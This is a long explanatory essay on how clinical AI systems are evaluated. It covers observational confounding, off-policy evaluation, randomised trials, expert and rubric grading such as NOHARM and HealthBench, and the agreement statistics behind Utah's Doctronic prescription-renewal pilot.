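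The AI Clinician tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than physicians gave. According to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, survival was highest among patients whose doses were closest to the AI Clinician's recommendations and fell as the difference grew. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* took this result to suggest that such dosing "exceeds by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians" in improving outcomes. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, made the more modest claim that the method could produce useful recommendations.

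In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues looked at the treatments the program proposed for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned the best strategy. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) proposed that clinicians examine individual cases in this way while a study is still being designed.

The survival pattern is weak evidence because physicians give the largest doses to the sickest patients. A program that never recommended a vasopressor would produce the same pattern as the AI Clinician. Patients who needed no vasopressor would match its advice and survive most often, and survival would fall steadily as the dose rose above zero. Yet following the program would kill some patients who need the drug.

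### Getting more out of the records

Two methods make better use of existing records. One is *target trial emulation*, which the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins did much to develop. Researchers first write down the trial they would run if they could, including who could join, which treatments they would compare and when follow-up would start. They then search the records for patients who fit that plan.

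For early liver cancer, an emulated trial might include only patients whom surgeons considered fit for either surgery or heat treatment, and count survival from the day of the decision. Yang and colleagues counted from the start of treatment, which can come sooner for some treatments than for others. An emulated trial would avoid that problem, but it could not adjust for facts that nobody recorded.

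The other method is *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how patients would fare under one set of decisions from records of patients treated under another. In its simplest form, researchers keep only the patients who happened to receive what the program recommends, and give extra weight to those who were unlikely to receive it:

estimated outcome = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / pᵢ

Yᵢ is the outcome for patient i, and pᵢ is the probability that physicians would give such a patient the recommended treatment. In the invented example, surgeons operate on 80% of patients with good liver function, so each of those who had surgery gets a weight of 1.25. They operate on 20% of those with poor liver function, who get a weight of 5. The estimate for a program that always recommends surgery is then

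(480 × 1.25 × 70% + 80 × 5 × 40%) / (480 × 1.25 + 80 × 5) = 58%

This is the true figure, whereas borrowing survival times at random gave 66%. The calculation works only because the records include liver function. Without it, every surgical patient would get the same weight and the estimate would return to 66%. The method also requires that, for every kind of patient, physicians sometimes did what the program recommends. If surgeons never operated on patients with poor liver function, no weighting could show how those patients would have fared after surgery.

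Sepsis treatment is harder to evaluate because it involves many decisions in a row, and researchers have to multiply the probabilities together. If physicians make the recommended choice half the time, only one patient in 1,024 will have received the recommended treatment at every one of ten decisions. The estimate can then depend on a few patients with very large weights. Five years after the AI Clinician appeared, Yu and Huang (2023) wrote in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* that sepsis programs still faced "a severe evaluation challenge".

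### Trials that followed the patients

Random assignment solves confounding because chance, rather than a physician's judgement, decides which care each patient gets. Few trials of language models have followed patients to see whether they got better. One of the largest took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care.

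In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers access to a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool read their notes during the visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

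Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and one clinic treated 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. After the researchers accounted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helped patients, though a modest benefit remains possible.

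The written plans did improve. When family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. Judging the same care by expert ratings and by patients' outcomes can thus lead to different conclusions.

One possible reason is that Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily miss a smaller effect. One of them, Alastair Denniston, points out in ICT&health's *Generative AI improves decision-making in general practice* that many illnesses in general practice clear up on their own, and that a trial might need over 100,000 patients to detect a small difference. Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure. Another possible reason is that the notes improved more than the care, since clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into them.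 The tool made no detectable difference to how often clinicians started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure or prescribed antibiotics correctly.

An earlier review of the tool at the same clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, gives another reason not to treat agreement as a stand-in for outcomes. Physicians who read 1,469 records found that the tool's advice on managing patients followed local guidelines 99% of the time, but that it made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the visits. More than half of these recommendations ended up in the clinician's final notes.

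A trial can detect a benefit when the outcome is common enough and the tool concentrates on patients at high risk. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes such a trial in 15,965 hospital patients. An AI system, not a language model, analyzed their electrocardiograms and warned physicians about those likely to die. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings had died, compared with 4.3% in the group without them.

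More trials of language models are planned, but some will not measure patients' health directly. MedPath's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* describes a planned trial of 1,000 intensive care patients, with medical errors as the main outcome. According to the registry entry on Syfrah, a trial at Mass General Brigham will test a tool that suggests heart failure drugs to cardiologists. Prescribing is a more convincing substitute for survival in this trial, because earlier randomised trials have shown that several of these drugs prolong life.

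### A physician and a model together

All these trials compare clinicians who have a tool with clinicians who don't, so the results depend on what clinicians do with the advice as well as on how good it is. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts at Penda, experts considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. Experts judged the clinicians' responses unjustified in 71.6% of the cases, so a better model might have made little difference to those patients.

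A physician with a model can also do worse than the model alone. MedPath's *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning on written cases. The model alone outscored both the physicians with access and those without it. In 60 liver cancer cases, HCC-STAR's first choice of treatment matched Cui and colleagues' reference standard 79% of the time. With its help, trainees improved from 63% to 73%, but more experienced physicians fell from 67% to 63%.

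A warning may also help patients just by making a busy clinician look again, even if the reasons given for it are poor. A successful trial would then justify using the tool, but it wouldn't show that the model reasons well.

Researchers could test a model's plans more directly by randomising only patients for whom the model and the physician propose different plans. Independent clinicians could first check that both plans are reasonable, and patients who consent could then receive one or the other at random. Patients for whom the plans match would get the same treatment either way, so including them dilutes the result. If a model and physicians agree on 80% of patients and the model's plans are better by 5 percentage points for the rest, the difference across all patients is only 1 point. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference,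 so randomising only the disagreements would take about one twenty-fifth as many participants, although researchers would have to screen about five patients to find each one.

Such a trial would leave out the most dangerous disagreements, since no one could ethically assign a patient to an unreasonable plan. It would also be a poor fit for the 78-year-old. If he fears a bleed more than a stroke, his doctor shouldn't choose his treatment at random, and counting strokes and bleeds wouldn't show whether he got the treatment he wanted.

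## Expert grading in place of a single recorded plan

Trials that follow patients are slow and expensive. A cheaper alternative is to have experts judge each plan, ideally without knowing who wrote it. An expert could approve both of the defensible plans for the 78-year-old, and could mark down the recorded plan if his doctor had forgotten to consider strokes. Expert grading therefore doesn't depend on premise 1, that the recorded plan was good, and it depends much less on premise 2, that a different plan is worse. But it works only if the experts can tell a good plan from a bad one with the information they have.

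### Grading the physician as well as the AI

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to an online urgent care clinic that the hospital group Cedars-Sinai runs with the company K Health. Patients answered about 25 questions in a chat, and K Health's system then proposed a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The system combines machine-learning models with rules from guidelines and is not a language model. A physician then saw the patient by video and made the final decisions. Physicians could scroll down to read the system's proposals, but nobody recorded whether they did.

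The system's decisions matched the physician's on every point in 262 visits (56.8%). Physicians with at least ten years' experience then graded both sets of decisions in all 199 mismatches and in a random sample of the matches. They rated the system's decisions optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' in 67.1%. The system got the better grade in 20.8% of visits and the physician in 11.3%.

An agreement study would have counted all 199 mismatches against the system, yet the graders rated the physician's decisions higher in only about 52 visits. They also judged both the physician's and the system's decisions inadequate or potentially harmful in about 5% of visits. Where those decisions matched, the system would have received credit in an agreement study for making the same mistake as the physician.

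The system's lead is less certain than it looks from these figures. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the grading. The graders could tell which decisions were the system's, because the two sets came in different formats. The comparison also leaves out 133 visits in which the system had low confidence and withheld most of its advice. The first two graders often disagreed, and 114 of the 199 mismatches needed a third grader.

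Much of the system's lead also came from visits for urinary symptoms, which made up about a fifth of the total but more than a third of the cases in which the system did better. In the remaining visits, the system did better in about 16% and the physician in about 12%. Graders often complained that physicians had treated recurrent urinary infections without ordering urine tests. The graders' instructions defined optimal care partly as following guidelines, which favours a system with guideline rules built in.

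The graders often preferred the physician's decisions when a patient's story had changed between the chat and the video call, for example when someone mentioned a recent COVID-19 infection only to the physician. The graders could see these changes because they had transcripts of the calls. If they had seen only the chat answers, they might have marked the physician down for decisions that didn't fit those answers.

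### Hiding who wrote the plan

Graders who know that an AI wrote a plan may mark it down if they distrust AI, or up if they work for the AI's maker. In *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by removing the labels that showed where each plan came from. They took 100 consecutive cases from a Croatian hospital's tumour board and gave GPT-5-Thinking and a DeepSeek model the same documents the board had, without its conclusions. Two lung cancer specialists from other hospitals graded the plans from 1 to 5.

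In the first 50 cases, GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.90 and the board 4.14. In the other 50, the board knew that someone would compare its decisions with an AI's. GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.79 in those cases and the board 4.34. The board's small improvement could easily be due to chance.

However, these averages measure different things. The board received one overall grade per case, while GPT-5-Thinking's figure is the mean of separate grades for scans, laboratory analysis of the tumour, and treatment. The model also received an overall grade for usefulness, which is closer to the board's grade. On that measure it averaged 4.82 in the first 50 cases and 4.50 in the second 50, where its lead over the board is 0.16 points instead of 0.45.

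The two specialists also agreed poorly before they discussed their grades. They gave the board's decision the same grade in only 30.7% of cases, and one was consistently harsher than the other. For the model's recommendations, their kappas ranged from −0.06 to 0.19. These kappas were low partly because nearly all the model's grades were high, which lowers kappa just as giving almost every patient the same treatment does.

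Removing the labels probably didn't hide the source either. The models were told to use standard sections and refer to guidelines, and GPT-5-Thinking's answers ran to roughly a thousand words. Viculin and colleagues acknowledge that "full checklist" answers may score well on such scales. They also reviewed low-scoring answers and found more serious problems than the averages suggest. In one case, a model recommended immunotherapy for a patient with a bulging aorta and a blood clot without discussing the danger to the blood vessels.

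A comparison at a cancer hospital in Hyderabad, India, found a much weaker preference for AI. According to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* (2026), ChatGPT's recommendation fully matched the tumour board's for 54.7% of 106 patients and partly matched it for 33%. Where the plans partly matched, reviewers preferred the AI's in 19.8% and the board's in 13.2%. These figures add up to 33%, so they must be shares of all 106 patients, or 21 cases against 14. Tossing a coin for each of the 35 cases would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in ten.

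Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues hid the source much better in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026). They used the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two physicians and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points: on arrival, after the emergency physician's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

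According to a preprint of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the researchers disguised the answers by extracting the diagnoses, spelling out abbreviations and presenting every answer as a plain ranked list. A physician who compared 100 disguised lists with the originals found that the meaning had changed in only one. Two other physicians then graded the lists. They had already read each patient's whole record, including later visits, to establish the final diagnosis.

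When asked who had written a list, one grader answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%. The first grader identified the source correctly for 15.2% of the lists, so nearly all of that grader's guesses were right. Some lists were evidently still recognisable, but far too few to explain the results.

When patients arrived and the least information was available, o1 listed the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 51 of the 76, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, o1's lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. Agreement between the graders had a kappa of 0.51, so the exact numbers depend somewhat on who did the grading. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

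The emergency experiment tested diagnosis, not treatment. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026), the AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro criticises a press release for describing the task as "emergency room decisions". Treatment plans would also be harder to disguise. A diagnosis can be cut to a few words, but a plan for the 78-year-old cut that short would lose the dose, the conditions for stopping the drug and the conversation about his wishes. Researchers could instead rewrite every plan in the same format and length, and have a clinician check that nothing important had changed.

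Brodeur and colleagues tested management on five written cases, using a scoring scheme that 25 experts had helped to develop. The median score was 89% for o1-preview, an early version of o1, and 34% for physicians using ordinary reference sources. The physicians' scores came from an earlier study, so nobody graded the two sets of answers side by side. Five cases is also a very small sample, and the physicians' low scores may partly reflect a scheme that gives points for writing down things they would do without mentioning.

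### Rating actions instead of whole plans

An overall grade does not show what a grader liked or disliked. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, which they have since updated, had experts rate individual actions instead. They built the test, NOHARM, in five steps:

1. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, in which a doctor at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice. They altered details to protect patients' privacy, and specialists checked each case and added missing information.
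2. They asked eight language models for good and bad actions in each case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 possible actions, or about 42 per case.
3. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its expected benefits outweighed its harms. Ratings of 7 to 9 mean that a plan should include the action, 1 to 3 that it shouldn't, and 4 to 6 that the matter is uncertain.
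4. The raters marked actions that were acceptable substitutes for one another, such as two equally good antibiotics, and actions that depended on others.
5. A language model identifies the actions in each written plan and matches them to the rated list. Leaving out an appropriate action counts as an error of omission, and including an inappropriate one as an error of commission.

The further a rating is from 5, the more an error counts. An error involving an action rated 1 or 9 has a weight of 24, one rated 2 or 8 a weight of 8, and one rated 3 or 7 a weight of 1. Suppose the experts gave these ratings for the 78-year-old:

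| Possible action | Rating | Weight | Model's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the risks of stroke and bleeding and ask what he wants | 9 | 24 | Included |
| Check his kidneys and blood count | 8 | 8 | Left out |
| See him again in three months | 7 | 1 | Included |
| Start an anticoagulant | 5 | Very small | Included |
| Add aspirin | 2 | 8 | Included |

Recall, R, is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes. Here it is 25 ÷ 33, or 76%. Precision, P, is the weighted share of the plan's rated actions that are appropriate. Ignoring the anticoagulant, that is also 25 ÷ 33, because of the aspirin. The main score combines them:

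F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The plan scores 76%, losing points for the missing blood tests and the added aspirin. It would score almost the same without the anticoagulant, so a model can recommend either defensible treatment with little effect on its score.

The weights are partly arbitrary. Wu and colleagues chose them because models' rankings changed little under similar weights, not because they had evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Rating actions separately also makes it harder to judge whether a plan is coherent. The links between actions help, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these links simplify how one decision depends on another in real care.

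The raters seem to have agreed very well on the actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate. For 95.5% of these, all three ratings fell within a span of three points, such as 7, 8 and 9. The figure leaves out the actions classed as uncertain, on which experts would probably disagree most.

### What NOHARM found

Wu and colleagues focused on 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The worst system's rate was about two-thirds of the 37% rate for doing nothing. The clinical tools did better as a group than the best general models.

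More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. An agreement study that compared only the main treatment would miss many of these. But the automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions involved follow-up or advice to the patient, which a doctor reading the plan might supply anyway. The percentages describe what could happen if someone followed the written advice and did nothing else, not how often patients would come to harm.

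NOHARM also includes ten altered versions of each case. Specialists agreed that the changes, such as an extra item of medical history, should not affect the advice. All the models did worse on these versions. The altered versions do not test whether a model changes its plan when a relevant detail changes.

Wu and colleagues told the NOHARM raters to consider harm to the patient but not cost, and many wasteful actions ended up in the uncertain range, where they hardly affect the score. Systems that order far more tests than physicians, as those in the *NEJM AI* study did, could therefore still score well.

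The researchers also randomised 101 US generalist physicians to different kinds of help. Each wrote plans for six cases: two using conventional resources without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. With access to AI, their plans scored modestly higher on average, but still below those of the leading models working alone.

Physicians who used GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and they often left out suggestions that the experts had rated appropriate. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and the suggestions GPT-5.4 gave them, so the physicians must have contributed useful actions that the model had missed.

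Random assignment rules out the confounding that affected the liver cancer studies. However, the experiment measured written plans, and at Penda Health better-rated plans did not detectably improve patients' health. The physicians also could not examine or question patients, so they could not use one of their main advantages over a model.

### Criteria written in advance

NOHARM's list of actions is a kind of *rubric*, a list of expert-written criteria for scoring a free-text answer. The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models in conversations about health. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench to study Google's AI summaries, explains that physicians wrote some criteria for a single conversation, while 34 others apply to many. Each criterion describes content that an answer should include or avoid. A language model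 checks each criterion separately, and the score depends on how many of the available points the answer earns.

For the 78-year-old, a response might gain points under one criterion for mentioning the stomach bleed and lose points under another for recommending aspirin alone. A model could earn full marks with either defensible plan if the physicians who wrote the criteria had thought of both. Anyone who disagrees with the score can see which criteria produced it, which they couldn't do with a single grade of 4 out of 5.

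Physicians can disagree even when they grade answers against specific criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether particular answers met particular criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Each case had only about two judgements on average, so larger panels would probably have shown some disagreement in more cases.

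The wording of the criteria can also affect the score. Suppose a criterion worth ten points requires an answer to explain the risk of bleeding and order a kidney test. An answer that does only one of these gets nothing, but it would get five points if the physicians had written two five-point criteria instead. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) split combined criteria while keeping the models' answers and the grader the same. Scores rose on some test sets and fell on others, partly because some criteria deduct points instead of awarding them.

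Language models can also agree with one another about grades while differing from physicians. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, three models graded the same 200 answers and their average scores differed by less than 3%, but a panel of physicians gave scores about 7 points higher. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a set of 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each, GPT-5.1 was also stricter than physicians, marking fewer criteria as met than either of two expert groups. Training a grader under physicians' supervision brought its judgements closer to those of both groups.

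### Tracing each criterion to evidence

A criterion can still reflect only its author's opinion. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by linking every criterion that states a medical claim to a specific passage in a guideline, textbook or similar source. Physicians checked that each passage applied to the patient in question. If a guideline changes, the researchers can find the criteria that depend on it.

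Their test has 1,536 items in Chinese. Some are multiple-choice questions about guidelines, others pair a patient description with a clear question, and the hardest present a real laboratory report with no stated problem. All ten AI systems got at least 97% of the guideline questions right. They earned 29% to 66% of the points on the patient descriptions and 18% to 45% on the laboratory reports. A system earned no points on any item where it made a listed safety error.

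On the laboratory reports, the systems earned an average of 77% of the points for identifying relevant findings, but only about 17% for matching the findings to evidence and 16% for recommending what to do next. The 17% probably understates their ability, because an answer had to name its source to earn those points and the systems weren't told to name sources. A system could also lose points for following an equivalent international guideline instead of a Chinese one, much as Watson for Oncology's recommendations matched physicians' plans less often in hospitals whose customs differed from New York's.

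Three physicians who had not written the criteria then graded one model's answers to 159 of the laboratory cases. They agreed least (kappas of 0.48 to 0.69) about *evidence application*, meaning whether the model had correctly judged that a rule applied to the patient and then used it properly. Even with explicit criteria, they differed over the step that matters most for someone like the 78-year-old. A guideline can establish that anticoagulants prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, but someone still has to decide how much his recent bleed counts against giving him one.

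### Whether this is agreement at one remove

A sceptic could object that expert grading still measures agreement with physicians, only different ones who have more time. Graders who share a false belief with the treating physicians will make the same mistakes. For example, if they believe that the invented heart attack patients without chest pain can safely go home, they will give a better model a lower grade for ordering tests, even if they don't know who wrote each plan.

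The objection is right about shared beliefs, but it overlooks the difference between choosing a plan and judging one. A surgeon who would inject one dose of a steroid can recognise that a colleague's different dose is also reasonable. In the K Health study, the system and the physician made different decisions in 199 visits, and the graders gave them equal marks in at least 51 of those. The graders could also prefer the system's decisions to the physician's, which is impossible when the system is scored on agreement with that physician.

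Some mistakes that physicians share are easier to find when graders explain their grades. If a grader marks down a test because "heart attacks cause chest pain", a colleague can check that claim against research. A low overall grade, or a recorded plan without the test, includes no reason to check. Linking grading criteria to evidence helps most where good trials exist, because without them a guideline may record little more than what a group of physicians agreed on.

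Graders also seem to like thorough answers, which models produce easily. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for shorter and longer answers to the same questions, and scores rose by about 5.8 percentage points for every extra 1,000 characters. Some of this increase may be deserved, since a longer answer can include more useful advice. Correcting for length changed the models' rankings only slightly, and Wu and colleagues found the same with NOHARM. Length therefore explains little of the difference between models, but it could still matter when researchers compare a model's full page with a busy physician's few lines.

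Time may also account for part of the difference. In *MedRealMM*, the best model did not outscore physicians who had time to deliberate, and those physicians also did better than the ones who had originally answered the patients online. A fair comparison would give both sides the same instructions and word limit and report how long the physicians had. In some tests, NOHARM gave models and physicians nearly the same instructions, except about length.

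Missing facts about the patient are harder to deal with. In the Kano trial, academic physicians who read only the notes saw a much larger benefit from the model's advice than the physicians who had met the patients. Most graders also have only the notes. If the 78-year-old's doctor noticed that he couldn't manage a pill box but didn't write it down, an expert might give the model a higher grade for starting a drug that he would take incorrectly. Recordings of the consultation would help, as the transcripts did in the K Health study, and so would asking the treating doctor to explain the plan before the graders see it.

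Later events can also supply some of the missing information. Brodeur and colleagues' graders knew each patient's eventual diagnosis, which made them much better judges of an early one. But knowing what happened later could distort a grader's judgment of treatment. If the 78-year-old had a stroke six weeks after his doctor withheld the anticoagulant, a grader who knew this might call the decision a mistake, even though it was reasonable when the doctor and the patient made it.

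## Agreement as a condition for letting a system prescribe

In Utah, officials are using agreement with physicians to help decide whether an AI system may renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The company Doctronic launched the service in January 2026. State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, but Utah has a "regulatory sandbox" in which officials can waive state laws for promising AI products (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026), so the state's own conditions are the main constraint on the service.

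The company and the state signed those conditions in October 2025, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. A patient proves their identity online and photographs the label of their medicine. Doctronic's system checks the prescription against pharmacy records, and the patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The system approves another 30, 60 or 90 days of the same treatment if the renewal fits the guidelines, and otherwise passes the request to a physician. The roughly 190 eligible drugs exclude controlled substances but include apixaban, an anticoagulant that someone like the 78-year-old might take.

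### The study behind the application

Doctronic's main evidence when it applied to the state was a study of a different task. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 consecutive urgent-care visits from March 2025. Doctronic's system questioned each patient in a text chat and wrote a note with possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video. The system's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2% (496 of 500). All the authors own shares in Doctronic.

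GPT-4 classified the plans as consistent or not, under lenient instructions. Two plans counted as consistent if they had a similar core approach, or if one contained everything important in the other plus more. They could differ on whether to run a test before treatment, provided they agreed on the final treatment. If one plan was only a phrase long, the other only had to take a similar approach.

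One published example shows how much this rule can hide. A 41-year-old woman had a sore throat. Doctronic's system thought a virus was the most likely cause and advised a test for strep, a bacterial infection, with antibiotics only if the test was positive. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just had strep, diagnosed strep and decided to treat it. GPT-4 judged that the plans matched. The clinician's written plan was mostly a note about reviewing the "plan of care from intake" with the patient, and the intake was apparently the chat with Doctronic's system. If so, GPT-4 was comparing the system's plan partly with that same plan.

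GPT-4 also wrongly ruled some pairs of plans inconsistent. In one example, both plans called for an endoscopy and a daily acid-reducing drug for a man who had trouble swallowing.

The 99.2% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often GPT-4 would accept unrelated plans. Doctronic's notes list at least four possible diagnoses, often with tests and drugs for several of them, so they will often contain whatever a clinician writes in one line. The researchers could have tested this by pairing each clinician's plan with the system's plan for a different patient with a similar complaint. If GPT-4 had accepted 80% of those pairs, 99.2% would be much less impressive. When GPT-4 rated how similar a physician's impression of the patient would be from the system's note and the clinician's, the average was only 6.1 out of 10.

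The clinicians had also received the system's note before each visit. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn the clinicians towards the system's conclusions, and write that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". Doctronic nevertheless cites the study in its proposal to the state as evidence of the "accuracy of our model".

Even a much stricter study of urgent care would provide little evidence about renewals. The most common problems in the 500 visits were sinusitis, flu and bronchitis, which are new illnesses that need a short course of treatment or none. High blood pressure was the main diagnosis in only about ten visits. A patient who wants a renewal already has a treatment, and the system has to find out whether anything since the last prescription has made it unsuitable. A system that treats sinusitis well can still fail to find out that a patient's kidneys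 have deteriorated.

### Three phases and no pass mark

The signed agreement reduces physicians' involvement in stages:

| Phase | Renewals that physicians review | When they review them |
|---|---|---|
| One | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | All, for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% each month | Afterwards |

Each month, Doctronic has to report to the state how many requests its system accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision. It also has to report complaints and any patient harm it learns about.

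Part 3C of the company's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, describes the reviews and lists "benchmarks" for each phase. These include the rate of agreement between physicians and the AI, but Part 3C does not give a rate that Doctronic must reach before moving to the next phase. The only numbers given for the first two phases are patient counts. In April 2026, officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, but they also gave no figure.

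This flexibility has some merit, because nobody knows what the right rate would be and the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time. But officials who choose a standard after seeing the results can easily choose one that the results already meet. Even a fixed rate of agreement would not be enough, because one dangerous renewal matters more than several needless referrals.

The number of patients also limits what the first phase can show. If physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found no dangerous ones, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 renewals without a dangerous one, the upper limit would be about 0.24%. The second phase is therefore important, but accounts of it differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, whereas the agreement calls for a review of every one.

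### The first five months

The state has published results from the first five months, all from phase one. Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

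For 1,000 requests, those percentages work out as follows, if "overly cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the prescription:

| System's decision | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Escalate | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The system and the first reviewer agreed on 655 + 193 = 848 requests, or about 85%. A program that renewed everything would have agreed with the reviewers on 74%. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is about 0.61, so the system clearly distinguished between patients to some extent.

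The two kinds of disagreement have very different consequences. The 87 needless escalations would delay patients' renewals. The 65 renewals that a physician wanted to hold back would reach the pharmacy if the system worked alone. Physicians saw a reason to wait in 258 of the 1,000 requests, and the system would have renewed 25% of those. Many of the 65 may have been harmless, but a regulator can learn more about the risk of removing the physician from this 25% than from the 85% or the 91%.

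### A second opinion only on disagreements

The published results also report that at least one physician considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases in which the system recommended it. This more flattering figure includes the judgment of a second physician, who looked at the case when the first reviewer wanted more information. *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, published by ICT&health, describes this as agreement "increasing to 97%".

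It could hardly have done anything else. The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the system, and so could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If the first reviewer agrees with a share *a* of the recommendations, and the second sides with the system in a share *s* of the rest, the final figure is

a + (1 − a)s

which is never lower than *a*. Here *a* is 91%, and *s* must have been about two-thirds to produce 97%. If the second physician had tossed a coin each time, the figure would still have risen to 95.5%.

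Statisticians call this procedure *discrepant analysis*. In studies of laboratory tests, it means comparing a new test with an established one and then rechecking only the samples on which the two disagree. Any sample that both tests got wrong still counts as a success.

To see how much the missing checks could matter, suppose the second physician had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first approved, and had objected to 5% of them, or 33. Both physicians would then have approved 622 of the 720 recommendations (86%), and the second would have approved 665 in total (92%). The share with at least one approval would still be 97%. The 5% is invented, and the true figure is unknown without a second review of some of the approved renewals.

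Doctronic's urgent-care study has the same gap. A physician reviewed the 97 visits in which GPT-4 had judged the main diagnoses to be different, and decided that in 36 of them the diagnoses were the same. Counting those as matches would raise agreement from 81% to 88%. The physician did not check whether GPT-4 had wrongly accepted matches in the other 400 or so visits.

Second reviews of disagreements are still worth doing because they help distinguish dangerous recommendations from those rejected by an overly particular reviewer. The state asked for a risk rating of each disagreement for the same reason. But to estimate how often physicians agree with the system, the second reviewer needs to review a random sample of all cases without knowing the first reviewer's decisions.

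### Reviewers who see the AI's answer

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. In principle, this comparison is better than the system's agreement rate alone, because it allows for honest differences of opinion. But the slides don't give the two rates or explain how officials measured agreement between clinicians.

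If the comparison used the second reviews, it is badly skewed. Those cases were already in dispute, and the second physician contradicted the first in about two-thirds of them. Physicians who agree on nearly every routine renewal could look quite unreliable if compared only on the hard ones, and the system would then have a very low standard to meet. Even in a fair sample, a system that reliably gives the majority's answer can match physicians more often than they match each other without having better judgement.

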